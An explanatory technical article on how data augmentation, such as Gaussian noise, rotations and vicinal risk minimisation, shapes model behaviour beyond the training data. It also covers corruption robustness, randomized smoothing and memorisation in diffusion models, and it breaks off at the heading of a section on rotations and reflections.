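# How data augmentation shapes what a model does beyond its training data

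## What data augmentation assumes about unseen data

Data augmentation gets more out of a limited set of examples by training a model on altered copies of them, such as a photograph flipped left to right, a recording with added hiss, or a reworded sentence. The copy usually keeps the original's label, the answer the model should learn to give, though some methods change the label by a fixed rule. Every alteration relies on an assumption about data that nobody collected. For example, an engineer who adds mirrored photographs of cats assumes that a mirrored cat is still a cat. These assumptions can be wrong, and they shape what the model does with new inputs.

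Suppose a program that sorts handwritten digits receives each image as a 16 by 16 grid of grey pixels, or 256 numbers, and returns a digit from 0 to 9. It gets every image in its training set right, and all of those images are upright. If one of the 3s is turned by 15 degrees, it looks almost the same to a person, but many of the 256 numbers change, and the training set has no label for the turned image. Two functions can both fit the training set perfectly while one returns 3 for the turned image and the other returns 8, and nothing in the data favours the one that returns 3. If the engineer adds copies of each image at random angles of up to 15 degrees, with the labels unchanged, the function that returns 8 no longer fits. The engineer has ruled it out without any new handwritten digits, by assuming that such a small rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows.

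A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the model's design, the procedure that searches for a solution, or augmentation. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) measured how much can depend on this bias. Between −π and π, the sine function and a certain polynomial of degree nine differ by less than 1.1%. Beyond π, the sine keeps oscillating while the polynomial rapidly diverges from it. A neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers) learned the sine from values inside that interval, with a relative error of 0.3% there and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x* had an error of 0.3% in both regions. The second network had an easier task, because one of its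 inputs was already the answer. But the two networks did equally well on the interval, and the whole difference outside it came from an assumption of periodicity. Aguilar and colleagues list augmentation among the ways to supply such an assumption. Here, that would mean adding a copy of each example with *x* shifted by 2π and the target value unchanged.

Checking the fit more carefully does not always help. Suppose two candidate processes differ by an average of ε on the training interval, and the learner has *n* measurements with noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues proved that any test on those measurements, including cross-validation, picks the right process with probability at most Φ(√*n* ε / 2σ) in the less favourable of the two cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This bound is close to one half when √*n* ε is small compared with σ.

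### From points to vicinities

Training needs a score. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how bad the prediction *f*(*x*) is when the right answer is *y*, and the aim is a function with a low expected loss over the distribution *P* from which inputs and answers come:

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Nobody knows *P*. The usual substitute is the average loss over the *n* training examples, which is called the empirical risk:

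$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This amounts to replacing *P* with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the *n* training examples a probability of 1/*n* and everything else zero. Its support, the region with nonzero probability, is a set of isolated points. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) attributes the trouble that high-capacity models have with empirical risk to the empty space between these points. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest form of that trouble, in which a network with about as many parameters as there are training examples can minimise the empirical risk by memorising the examples.

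Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed an alternative that one of them, Vladimir Vapnik, had sketched the year before. They replaced each isolated point with a density $P_{x_i}$ spread around it, and left the label alone. The quantity to minimise is then the vicinal risk:

$$R_{vic}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x)$$

The density around one example is called its vicinity, and the average of all the vicinities is a proxy distribution that stands in for the unknown *P*. For the digit program, the vicinity of a particular 3 consists of that 3 at every angle from −15 to 15 degrees, each equally likely. If every vicinity shrinks to just the example itself, the expected loss under the proxy distribution equals the empirical risk.

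In practice hardly anyone computes the integral. Each time an image comes up in training, the software rotates it by a random angle, measures the loss on the result and adjusts the model slightly. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws, with one draw per image per step. One draw is a poor estimate of the average over all angles, but training works because the draws accumulate over many images and many passes through the data. Balestriero and colleagues derived formulas for the expectation and variance of images under common alterations, and found that it takes about 10,000 draws to capture what an augmentation conveys about a single image. Even with thousands of images, they found, training must go through at least 50 altered versions of the whole set. A short training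 run may therefore impose the engineer's assumption only in part.

According to Chapelle and colleagues, success depends on the quality of the density estimate and the size of the function class, the set of functions that the model can represent. Either can make up for a weakness in the other. A model that can only draw straight boundaries cannot bend around individual examples, so it may do well even with the empirical distribution, a very crude estimate of *P*. If the class contains every possible function, the minimiser under the empirical distribution may do anything away from the examples. Under a proxy distribution, it must choose the label with the most weight at each input, and this choice is close to the best possible if the weights are close to those in *P*. For Gaussian vicinities, this unrestricted minimiser is an older method, the Parzen window classifier, which chooses the label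 with the greatest total weight from the training examples, with closer examples weighted more heavily.

A rich class of functions is dangerous when combined with a poor estimate of *P*. Large neural networks can represent such a class, so the choice of vicinity matters a great deal, although their training also restrains them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) stresses that gradient descent, the stepwise adjustment of parameters to lower the loss, reaches only some of the functions that a network could represent. Chapelle and colleagues admitted that they had no full theory of the trade-off, but the general direction is clear. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) writes the loss on augmented data as an expected loss under a distribution *Q*, and the closer *Q* is to *P*, the closer this loss is to the expected loss under *P*, which is the one that matters.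 Later work has used this relationship to derive bounds on the error.

Chapelle and colleagues also proved an identity that gives a second view of the same procedure. Let $N_\sigma$ be a Gaussian of width σ and let ∗ stand for convolution, the operation that blurs one function with another. Then

$$\int \ell(f(x),y)\,[N_\sigma * dP_{emp}(\cdot,y)](x) = \int [\ell(f(\cdot),y) * N_\sigma](x)\, dP_{emp}(x,y)$$

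Blurring the training examples gives the same average loss as leaving them in place and blurring the loss function instead. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" for every number above 0, and the training set has a positive example at 1. The classifier is right there, so its error is zero. If the example is spread into a Gaussian of width 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 0, where the classifier is wrong. For an example at 2, the share is about 2%. The same numbers result from leaving both examples in place and replacing the error function, which jumps at 0, with a smooth slope that equals 0.16 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. Blurring the data therefore has the same effect as penalising a boundary that runs close to an example. For linear functions and squared error, it yields ridge regression, a standard method that discourages large weights. Rotation is not a blur of one fixed shape, but the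 idea still applies. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) uses an "orbit-averaged" loss, which replaces the loss at an example with the average loss over all its transformed versions.

### What the shape of a vicinity assumes

Vapnik suggested defining the vicinity as either a uniform density over everything within a certain distance of the example or a Gaussian centred on it, as *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) reports. Both assume that small changes in any direction leave the label unchanged. For the digit program, these changes are random speckle on the pixels. The assumption is modest but somewhat odd, because most of the resulting images are grainy in a way that real handwriting is not. *SSMBA* (2020) instead uses a vicinity that covers only the part of the neighbourhood where real data lie. It relies on the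 common assumption that such data cluster around a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space that contains them.

An engineer who knows an invariance, a transformation of the input that leaves the output the same, can stretch the vicinity along it. Chapelle and colleagues treat synthetic rotations and translations of characters as densities elongated in this way. The rotated versions of a 3 trace a curve through the 256-dimensional space, and copies at angles of up to 15 degrees cover a short arc of it. The arc doesn't include versions with speckle or thicker strokes, so a model could handle every copy on it correctly and still fail on images just beside it.

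The limiting case of a stretched vicinity is older than the general framework. Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1992), in *Tangent Prop*, wanted a network to learn an invariance without wading through near-duplicate images. Their procedure, tangent propagation, first rotates an image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides the difference by the angle. The result, the tangent vector *t*, is the direction in which the image starts to move when it turns. Training then penalises any change in the network's output along *t*. A short calculation connects this with augmentation. Move an example *x* by a random amount *a* along *t*, where *a* has mean zero and variance σ². To first order the output becomes *f*(*x*) + *ad*, where *d* is the slope of *f* in the direction *t*, and the average squared error is

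$$E\left[(f(x) + ad - y)^2\right] = (f(x) - y)^2 + \sigma^2 d^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the penalty. Leen (1994), in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, showed that, in general, adding transformed examples is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the original cost. For infinitesimal transformations, the coefficient of that term reduces to the variance of the distortions. In the 2000 paper's terms, tangent propagation uses a Gaussian vicinity that extends along the tangent directions, and it extends further for invariances the engineer wants to enforce more strongly.

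Simard and colleagues used a toy problem, a curve with three flat stretches, to compare training on several points per stretch with training on one point per stretch plus a penalty on the slope. The first method took about 8,000 passes through the data to converge, and the second took 1,300. They estimated the penalty's overall speed-up at about tenfold. Training on transformed copies still became more common in practice, and in 2017 Zhang and colleagues called augmentation the method of choice for training on examples similar to the originals. Copies can cover larger transformations than a slope penalty, which concerns only tiny ones, because an engineer can rotate a copy by as much as seems safe.

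Augmentation also assumes a size for the vicinity, which is how far an example can be altered and still keep its label. A 6 rotated by 15 degrees is still a 6. If any angle is allowed, the vicinities of the 6s overlap those of the 9s, so the proxy distribution attaches both labels to the same image and no function can match both. Bouyahia and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which small alterations keep the augmented data faithful but add little regularisation, while large ones add more regularisation but make the data less faithful.

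Chapelle and colleagues tested the effect of vicinity size on the Wisconsin breast-cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements per case. They trained linear classifiers with round Gaussian vicinities, once with the same width for every example and once with each example's width proportional to its average distance from its five nearest neighbours in the training set, so that isolated examples got wider vicinities than crowded ones. They compared these classifiers with support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes; the soft version allows some examples on the wrong side. The error rates are averages over 100 runs.

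| Method | 10 training examples | 20 training examples | 40 training examples | 80 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin support vector machine | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | 11.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Vicinities of fixed width | 10.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Vicinities of adaptive width | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The last two rows share a function class, so the gap between them comes from the density estimate alone. The gap is 1.2 percentage points with 10 examples and 0.2 with 80. This fits the account of the two factors, since a guess about the space around the examples should matter most when there are few of them. But the gains are small, the table doesn't report the spread between runs, and Chapelle and colleagues called their results preliminary. The test and training cases also came from the same collection, so the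 experiment doesn't show what happens with less familiar kinds of data, such as measurements from different equipment.

In all of this, the copy inherits the label of its original, though the same paper contains a partial exception. For unlabelled examples, Chapelle and colleagues used the model's own output at the example as the target throughout its vicinity. The method still assumes that neighbours share the same answer, but makes no assumption about which answer is right. On a toy problem with 20 labelled points, adding 100 unlabelled ones reduced the error from 5.0% to 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues later extended the vicinity to labels, writing it as a joint density over altered inputs and altered labels. This allows for mixup, their method of blending two examples and their labels in the same proportion. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) also counts label smoothing as a form of vicinal risk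 minimisation. Label smoothing leaves the input unchanged and moves a little of the probability from the given label to the others.

### Three places off the training data

An input that is not a training example can lie inside a vicinity, in a gap between examples, or outside the support of the proxy distribution. Training affects the model's behavior differently in each case.

Training directly constrains the model's answers in the vicinity of a training example. A 3 rotated by 10 degrees contributes to the vicinal risk, so misclassifying it increases that risk. Whether the model's answer is correct depends only on whether the assumption behind the label is true and whether training ran long enough to enforce it.

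The constraint between examples is indirect unless their vicinities overlap or some augmentation fills the gap. Simard and colleagues drew a curve that matched the target at four points but strayed far from it in between; matching the slopes at those points as well brought it much closer. The model's behavior in a gap depends on the gap's width and on how the model bridges it. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the functions they compute are made up of flat pieces. A straight piece of width *h* that meets a curve at both ends misses it by at most *h*²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, so halving the gap cuts this bound to a quarter. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the function *x*² with small ReLU networks of fixed size and saw the error fall from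 0.399 to 0.052 as the number of training points rose from 5 to 150. The number of usable bends in the network hardly changed, and the extra points mostly improved where the bends were placed.

Pictures of curves can mislead here, because in one dimension a new input usually has training examples on both sides. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data, the region that weighted averages of the examples can reach. A 16-by-16 image has 256 dimensions, so by that measure nearly every test image is an extrapolation, including the ones that classifiers handle well. The hull is therefore a poor guide to where classifiers start to fail. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) contrasts this definition with that of Xu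 and colleagues, in which extrapolation begins outside the support of the training distribution. The second definition is more useful for augmentation, because altered copies change the support by design. Gaussian vicinities have nonzero density everywhere, so for practical purposes a region that random sampling will never reach counts as outside the support.

In that outer region, the model's outputs do not affect the vicinal risk. If training used rotations of up to 15 degrees, a 3 turned by 90 degrees lies in this region, and the model's answer depends on its architecture and training procedure. Xu and colleagues showed that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the training range along any direction from the origin, and proved it for two-layer networks under idealised conditions. Such networks therefore miss most curved targets, including quadratics and cosines.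 Rocha and colleagues caution that the theorem covers only ReLU, and that intuition is a poor substitute for measuring how other units behave. A single GELU unit, which is smoother, flattens out on one side, but a network of them diverged on both. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a different pattern, in which outputs drift towards a constant that is often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. The sine network of Aguilar and colleagues, built from saturating units, also levelled off.

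Augmentation can still affect predictions far from any augmented copy. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution extends in every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant during training, or restricted some dimensions to one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Copies that vary what the original data held fixed can therefore improve distant predictions, but only if the rule the network extends also holds there.

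## Gaussian noise: assuming that nearby inputs share a label

Few augmentations use less knowledge of the data than Gaussian noise. It replaces each example *x* with *x* + ε and keeps the label, where ε is a fresh Gaussian vector with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². Its effect far from the data depends on the function class and is easiest to work out for linear functions.

### Noise as a penalty on slope

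Suppose the model is *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b* and the loss is the squared error. Noise shifts the output by *w*·ε, which has mean zero and, because the entries of ε are independent, variance σ²‖*w*‖², or σ² times the sum of the squared weights. As with small moves along a tangent vector, this variance is simply added to the squared error:

$$E\left[(f(x) + w\cdot\varepsilon - y)^2\right] = (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

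Minimising this over the training set is ridge regression. The result is exact for any amount of noise, and the noise needn't be Gaussian, because the result depends only on its mean and variance.

Suppose the training set has two (input, target) pairs, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and σ² = 0.25. A typical copy is then about half a unit from its original. If the model is a line through the origin, *f*(*x*) = *wx*, the vicinal risk is (*w* − 1)² + 0.25*w*², which is smallest at *w* = 1/1.25 = 0.8. This line predicts 2.4 at *x* = 3, whereas the line fitted without noise has slope 1 and predicts 3.

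A model that can represent every function arrives at a different answer from the same copies. Under squared error, the best output at each input is an average of the targets, weighted by how much of the proxy distribution there comes from each example:

$$f^*(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}} = \tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

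At *x* = 3 this is tanh 12, which is within one part in ten billion of 1. The same vicinities therefore produce a prediction of 2.4 in one function class and almost exactly 1 in the other. The curve fits the copies better, with a vicinal risk of about 0.07 compared with 0.20 for the line. But that is weak evidence about *x* = 3, because only about one copy in 63,000 lands beyond it. The line is closer to the truth there if the targets are measurements of something that grows with *x*, while the curve is closer if they are class labels.

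Neural networks fall between these extremes. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what a little noise does to any smooth model. Expanding the output in powers of the noise and keeping terms up to σ² gives

$$E\left[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\right] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\left[\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 + (f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)\right]$$

The first term in the square brackets is the squared slope, which for a linear function is ‖*w*‖². The second contains the curvature, ∇²*f*, and is awkward because it has no lower limit. It is negative wherever the output lies below the target and the function curves upwards. Bishop showed that this term drops out at the minimum. The best function passes within about σ² of the average target at each input, so the factor *f*(*x*) − *y*, averaged over the targets, is of order σ². The whole term then contributes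 only at order σ⁴, which the expansion neglects. The remaining penalty on slope is a classical one called Tikhonov regularisation. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, Bishop found the same penalty divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability, so a given slope is penalised more where the model is nearly certain.

The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a model flexible enough to reach the average target. How small the noise must be depends on the curvature. The curve 1 + 4(*x* − 1)² passes through the example (1, 1) with zero slope, so the approximation adds no penalty. The true average loss over the copies is 48σ⁴, which is a negligible 0.0003 when σ² = 0.0025 but 3 when σ² = 0.25. The approximation can also fail when data is scarce. With only two training points, a flexible function can be flat at both and do anything in between,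 so a penalty on the slope at those points can't determine where it should cross from −1 to 1. Minimizing the full vicinal risk puts the crossing at 0.

Leen's exact formula for the loss added by transformed examples, including noisy ones, has two parts. The first measures how much the output changes when the input moves, and the second measures how far those changes correlate with the model's existing errors. For a linear model the correlation is zero, which is why ridge regression needs no approximation. Leen also warned that training on transformed copies and training with a penalty are equivalent only in where the minimum lies. They may approach it by different routes and at different speeds.

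Adding noise to the inputs can also be seen as changing the target. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data*, described the effective target as the original target convolved with the noise density. If the inputs are evenly spread and the true target is the wave sin 4*x*, noise with σ = 0.5 reduces the wave's height by a factor of e⁻², to about 14% of the original. A model trained this way will miss most of a real pattern finer than the noise.

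### Vanishing noise and the widest margin

Training with noise that shrinks towards zero does not give the same result as training without noise. If a flat boundary can separate two classes, infinitely many usually can, and without noise a linear classifier scored by its share of errors has a loss of zero with any of them. With noise of standard deviation σ, an example at distance *m* from the boundary contributes an error of Φ(−*m*/σ), the share of its noisy copies that land on the wrong side.

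If one boundary's nearest example is at distance 1 and another's is at distance 0.8, the closer example produces about 110 times as many errors at σ = 0.2 and about 80 million times as many at σ = 0.1. As σ falls further, the nearest example outweighs all the rest, however many there are, and the best boundary approaches that of a hard-margin support vector machine, which is as far as possible from its nearest example. Chapelle and colleagues, who credit the proof to Tong and Koller, stress that one first finds the minimiser for each σ and then lets σ shrink.

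The preference is extremely weak. At σ = 0.1, fewer than one copy in 10¹⁵ crosses a boundary 0.8 away, so the preference would never affect a training run that samples copies. Chapelle and colleagues avoided sampling by training a single unit with a smooth, S-shaped output in place of the blurred error function. Letting the weights grow slowly from small values has roughly the effect of reducing σ, and stopping early amounts to choosing a value for it. They used this method to tell handwritten 1s from other digits. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the hard-margin machine had an error rate of 2.94% and the noise-based classifier 2.08%, so the limit of vanishing noise was not the best setting.

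As σ shrinks, an unrestricted model's output, tanh(*x*/σ²), sharpens into a step at 0, and the model assigns every input the target of its nearest training example. A linear model reaches the widest margin only because its boundary cannot bend around individual examples.

### Which image corruptions noise training helps

In images, "nearby in any direction" is a narrower assumption than it sounds. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, a noisy copy lies about 5.5 from its original, because 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image just as far, but in a single direction, along which the noise typically moves a copy by only 0.1. The brightened image is therefore 55 standard deviations from the original, so noise training includes nothing like it, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

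In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how training with noise affects a classifier's accuracy on several kinds of corrupted image. They used CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The noise level varied at random during training, up to σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.4 on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severity levels.

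| Test images | CIFAR-10, no noise training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, no noise training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 42.1% | 67.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
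| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 69.8% | 66.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

Training with Gaussian noise can also help with corruptions that look nothing like it. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on glass-blurred images by 24 points, but it lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 25 points and on foggy images by 18. These losses don't show in the average over all 15 corruptions, which rose from 77.3% to 82.9%.

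Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. An image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and shade and fast waves for edges and texture. Natural images have most of their energy in the slow waves. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, so it obscures the fast waves first. A network trained on noisy copies can lower its loss by relying less on fine detail and more on slow variation, which is what fog and contrast changes mainly alter.

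They tested this explanation by adding single waves of fixed strength to test images. Noise training made the classifier much more robust to fast waves and somewhat less robust to the slowest. When they added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the classifier trained without noise made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. They also trained a classifier behind a filter that removed fine detail. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, but rose to 87.7% on glass blur. This is the strongest evidence, because the filter forces the classifier to rely on slow variation without any noise and produces similar gains and losses.

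Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not always make a model robust to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", which has the same strength at each frequency as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though the classifier had become more robust to slow waves added one at a time. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fast waves, which carry little of a natural image, but needs the slow ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the normal statistics of images. Later work confirmed the drawbacks of targeted noise and mostly turned to mixtures of alterations, which *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) credits with better overall robustness.

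### A guarantee from averaging over noise

Noise training encourages a model to give the same answer throughout a vicinity but doesn't guarantee that it will. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a guarantee by using noise at test time as well. Their method runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the leading class has probability *p* > ½ when the noise has width σ. Then no shift of the input shorter than

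$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, for example, *R* is about 0.58.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the leading class a probability of *p* at the original input, this probability falls fastest for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the input's movement. After a move of length *r*, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which falls to one half exactly when *r* = *R*. For any other classifier with the same *p*, the probability is at least as high. The theorem therefore holds for every classifier, including one trained without noise. Noise training matters because an ordinary network may classify noisy copies of an input inconsistently, which makes *p* low and the guaranteed radius small or nonexistent.

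The certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying classifier, and it guarantees only stability, so a misclassified image can have a large radius. The radius is also a straight-line distance across all the pixel values, so on a 32-by-32 colour image, *R* = 0.58 covers a uniform brightening of only about 0.01 per pixel. Fog, rotation or a different camera usually moves an image much further than that. The software can only estimate *p* from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. At a confidence level of 99.9%, it is no more than about 3.8σ, even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer.

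### Training a model to remove noise

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, also learns from noisy copies, but its target is the clean image instead of a label. During training, the software picks an image, picks a noise level σ from a wide range, adds the noise, and scores the network by the squared error of its attempt to recover the original. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise *z* and lowers σ step by step. In a common deterministic version, it moves *z* according to

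$$\frac{dz}{d\sigma} = \frac{z - D(z,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

where *D*(*z*, σ) is the network's estimate of the clean image. As σ falls, *z* moves towards that estimate.

The two-point example is a small version of this problem. Its targets equal its clean inputs, so it describes a dataset of two one-pixel images with the values −1 and 1. The exact denoiser, tanh(*z*/σ²), takes every positive starting value to 1 and every negative one to −1, so generation only returns the training data. The best linear denoiser is *z*/(1 + σ²), which at σ² = 0.25 is the line with slope 0.8. Solving the equation with this denoiser shrinks *z* in proportion to √(1 + σ²). A starting value drawn from wide Gaussian noise therefore becomes a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean and variance of the training data. It might be 0.3 or −1.7, and will almost never be −1 or 1. The linear model generates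 new values because it can't represent the exact solution.

The exact denoiser has the same form for any finite dataset:

$$D(z,\sigma) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A denoiser that minimises the training loss exactly outputs an average of the training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy image *z*. At high noise the average is a blur because many images contribute. As σ falls, an image that is slightly closer than the others gains weight, *z* moves towards it, and the move increases its weight again, until only that training image remains. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this feedback as the mechanism of memorisation. Similarly, the unrestricted classifier predicts the label of the nearest training example as its noise vanishes. A diffusion model can therefore produce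 an original image only by failing to minimise the training loss exactly, which does not explain why the failure produces sensible pictures.

### Where new images come from

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design imposes two constraints, equivariance and locality. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output to match, except for effects at the edges of the image. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of input pixels around it. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser in closed form under each constraint and under both together.

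The best equivariant denoiser is the exact denoiser for a dataset augmented with every shifted copy of every training image, so equivariance alone lets a model generate only shifted training images. Locality makes a larger difference, because the denoiser then compares the patch around each pixel with patches at the same position in the training images, and distant parts of the picture can match different training images. With both constraints, a patch can match one from any position, and the result is a mosaic of pieces from the whole training set.

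Suppose the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image. The exact denoiser can produce only those two images, but a local denoiser that computes each pixel from a 3-by-3 patch can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Kamb and Ganguli compared these formulas with trained networks image by image, starting both from the same noise. They set one quantity by measurement: the patch size at each noise level, which shrinks as generation proceeds. On four simple datasets of small images, the better of their formulas matched the outputs of purely convolutional networks with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also reproduced mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of generation, the patches are less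 than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture forms a leg without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

The agreement is weaker for networks with attention layers, which directly connect distant parts of an image. Many practical diffusion models include these layers. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. The network's images often resembled the predicted mosaic, but with part of it formed into a coherent object, which the theory does not explain.

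More recent work disputes where the locality comes from. According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues traced it mainly to correlations in the training images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and not to the network's design. A denoiser that uses those correlations will rely mostly on nearby pixels even if its architecture doesn't require it. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, supports this by reporting that the Wiener filter predicts trained networks better than several recent models built on the exact denoiser. The Wiener filter is the best linear denoiser for data with given correlations, so it is a many-dimensional version of the line with slope 0.8. The survey also reports that the most accurate formula so far combines Kamb and Ganguli's constrained denoiser with a locality that comes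 from the data.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, expressed Kamb and Ganguli's model and its rivals in one general formula. All of these models use patches with hard edges, which weight every pixel inside equally and ignore the rest. For three earlier patch-based models, they replaced the hard edges with graded weights and adjusted the weights to match a trained CIFAR-10 network. This reduced the error for all three, most at intermediate noise levels, where it had been highest. Of the augmentations they tried, only adding mirrored and synthetic images to the stock of patches consistently improved the match. Since they tuned the weights on the network's own outputs, the better fit shows that soft patches describe a trained denoiser well, but not why training produces them. They also point to earlier findings that networks of different designs,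 and even networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, often turn the same noise into nearly the same image. This similarity is easier to explain if much of the bias comes from the data.

These formulas all describe a finished denoiser, although *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) suggests that Kamb and Ganguli's can in a sense count as an exact solution for training dynamics too. A formula for the minimum doesn't include how long training lasts, but in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues found that this matters a great deal. They trained a convolutional network with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and checked for memorisation as training went on. They counted a generated face as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than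 a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many images were in the training set. Memorised faces began to appear later, after roughly 300 steps for every image in the set. By these figures, a model trained on 1,000 faces generates good new ones between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and a model trained on 10,000 does so until about 3 million. The delay still grew in proportion to the number of images when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. The network was then trained on each image equally often, so less frequent training on each image is not the only reason that larger sets delay memorisation.

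Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay in memorization to the order in which networks learn. At low noise, the exact denoiser for the training set has a smooth part, which is close to the ideal denoiser for the true distribution, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training images. Gradient descent fits the smooth part first and needs much longer to fit the jagged one. They derived the same two timescales mathematically for a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed, trained on Gaussian data.

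The two explanations cover different conditions. A network that can use only 17 by 17 pixels of a 32-by-32 image, like one that Kamb and Ganguli tested, cannot represent the exact denoiser however long it trains. The face experiment used a U-Net, which can in principle draw on the whole image, and with small training sets it did eventually memorise. Stopping training in time kept its images new. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that, above some number of training images, a network of a given size can no longer represent the exact denoiser and the length of training stops mattering. They tested only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, so that threshold is unknown for larger models. Their step counts also won't carry over directly to most diffusion models, which are trained with the Adam algorithm. In their tests on synthetic data, training with Adam reached both stages in far fewer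 steps.

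## Rotations and reflections: does a learned symmetry hold for new kinds of input?

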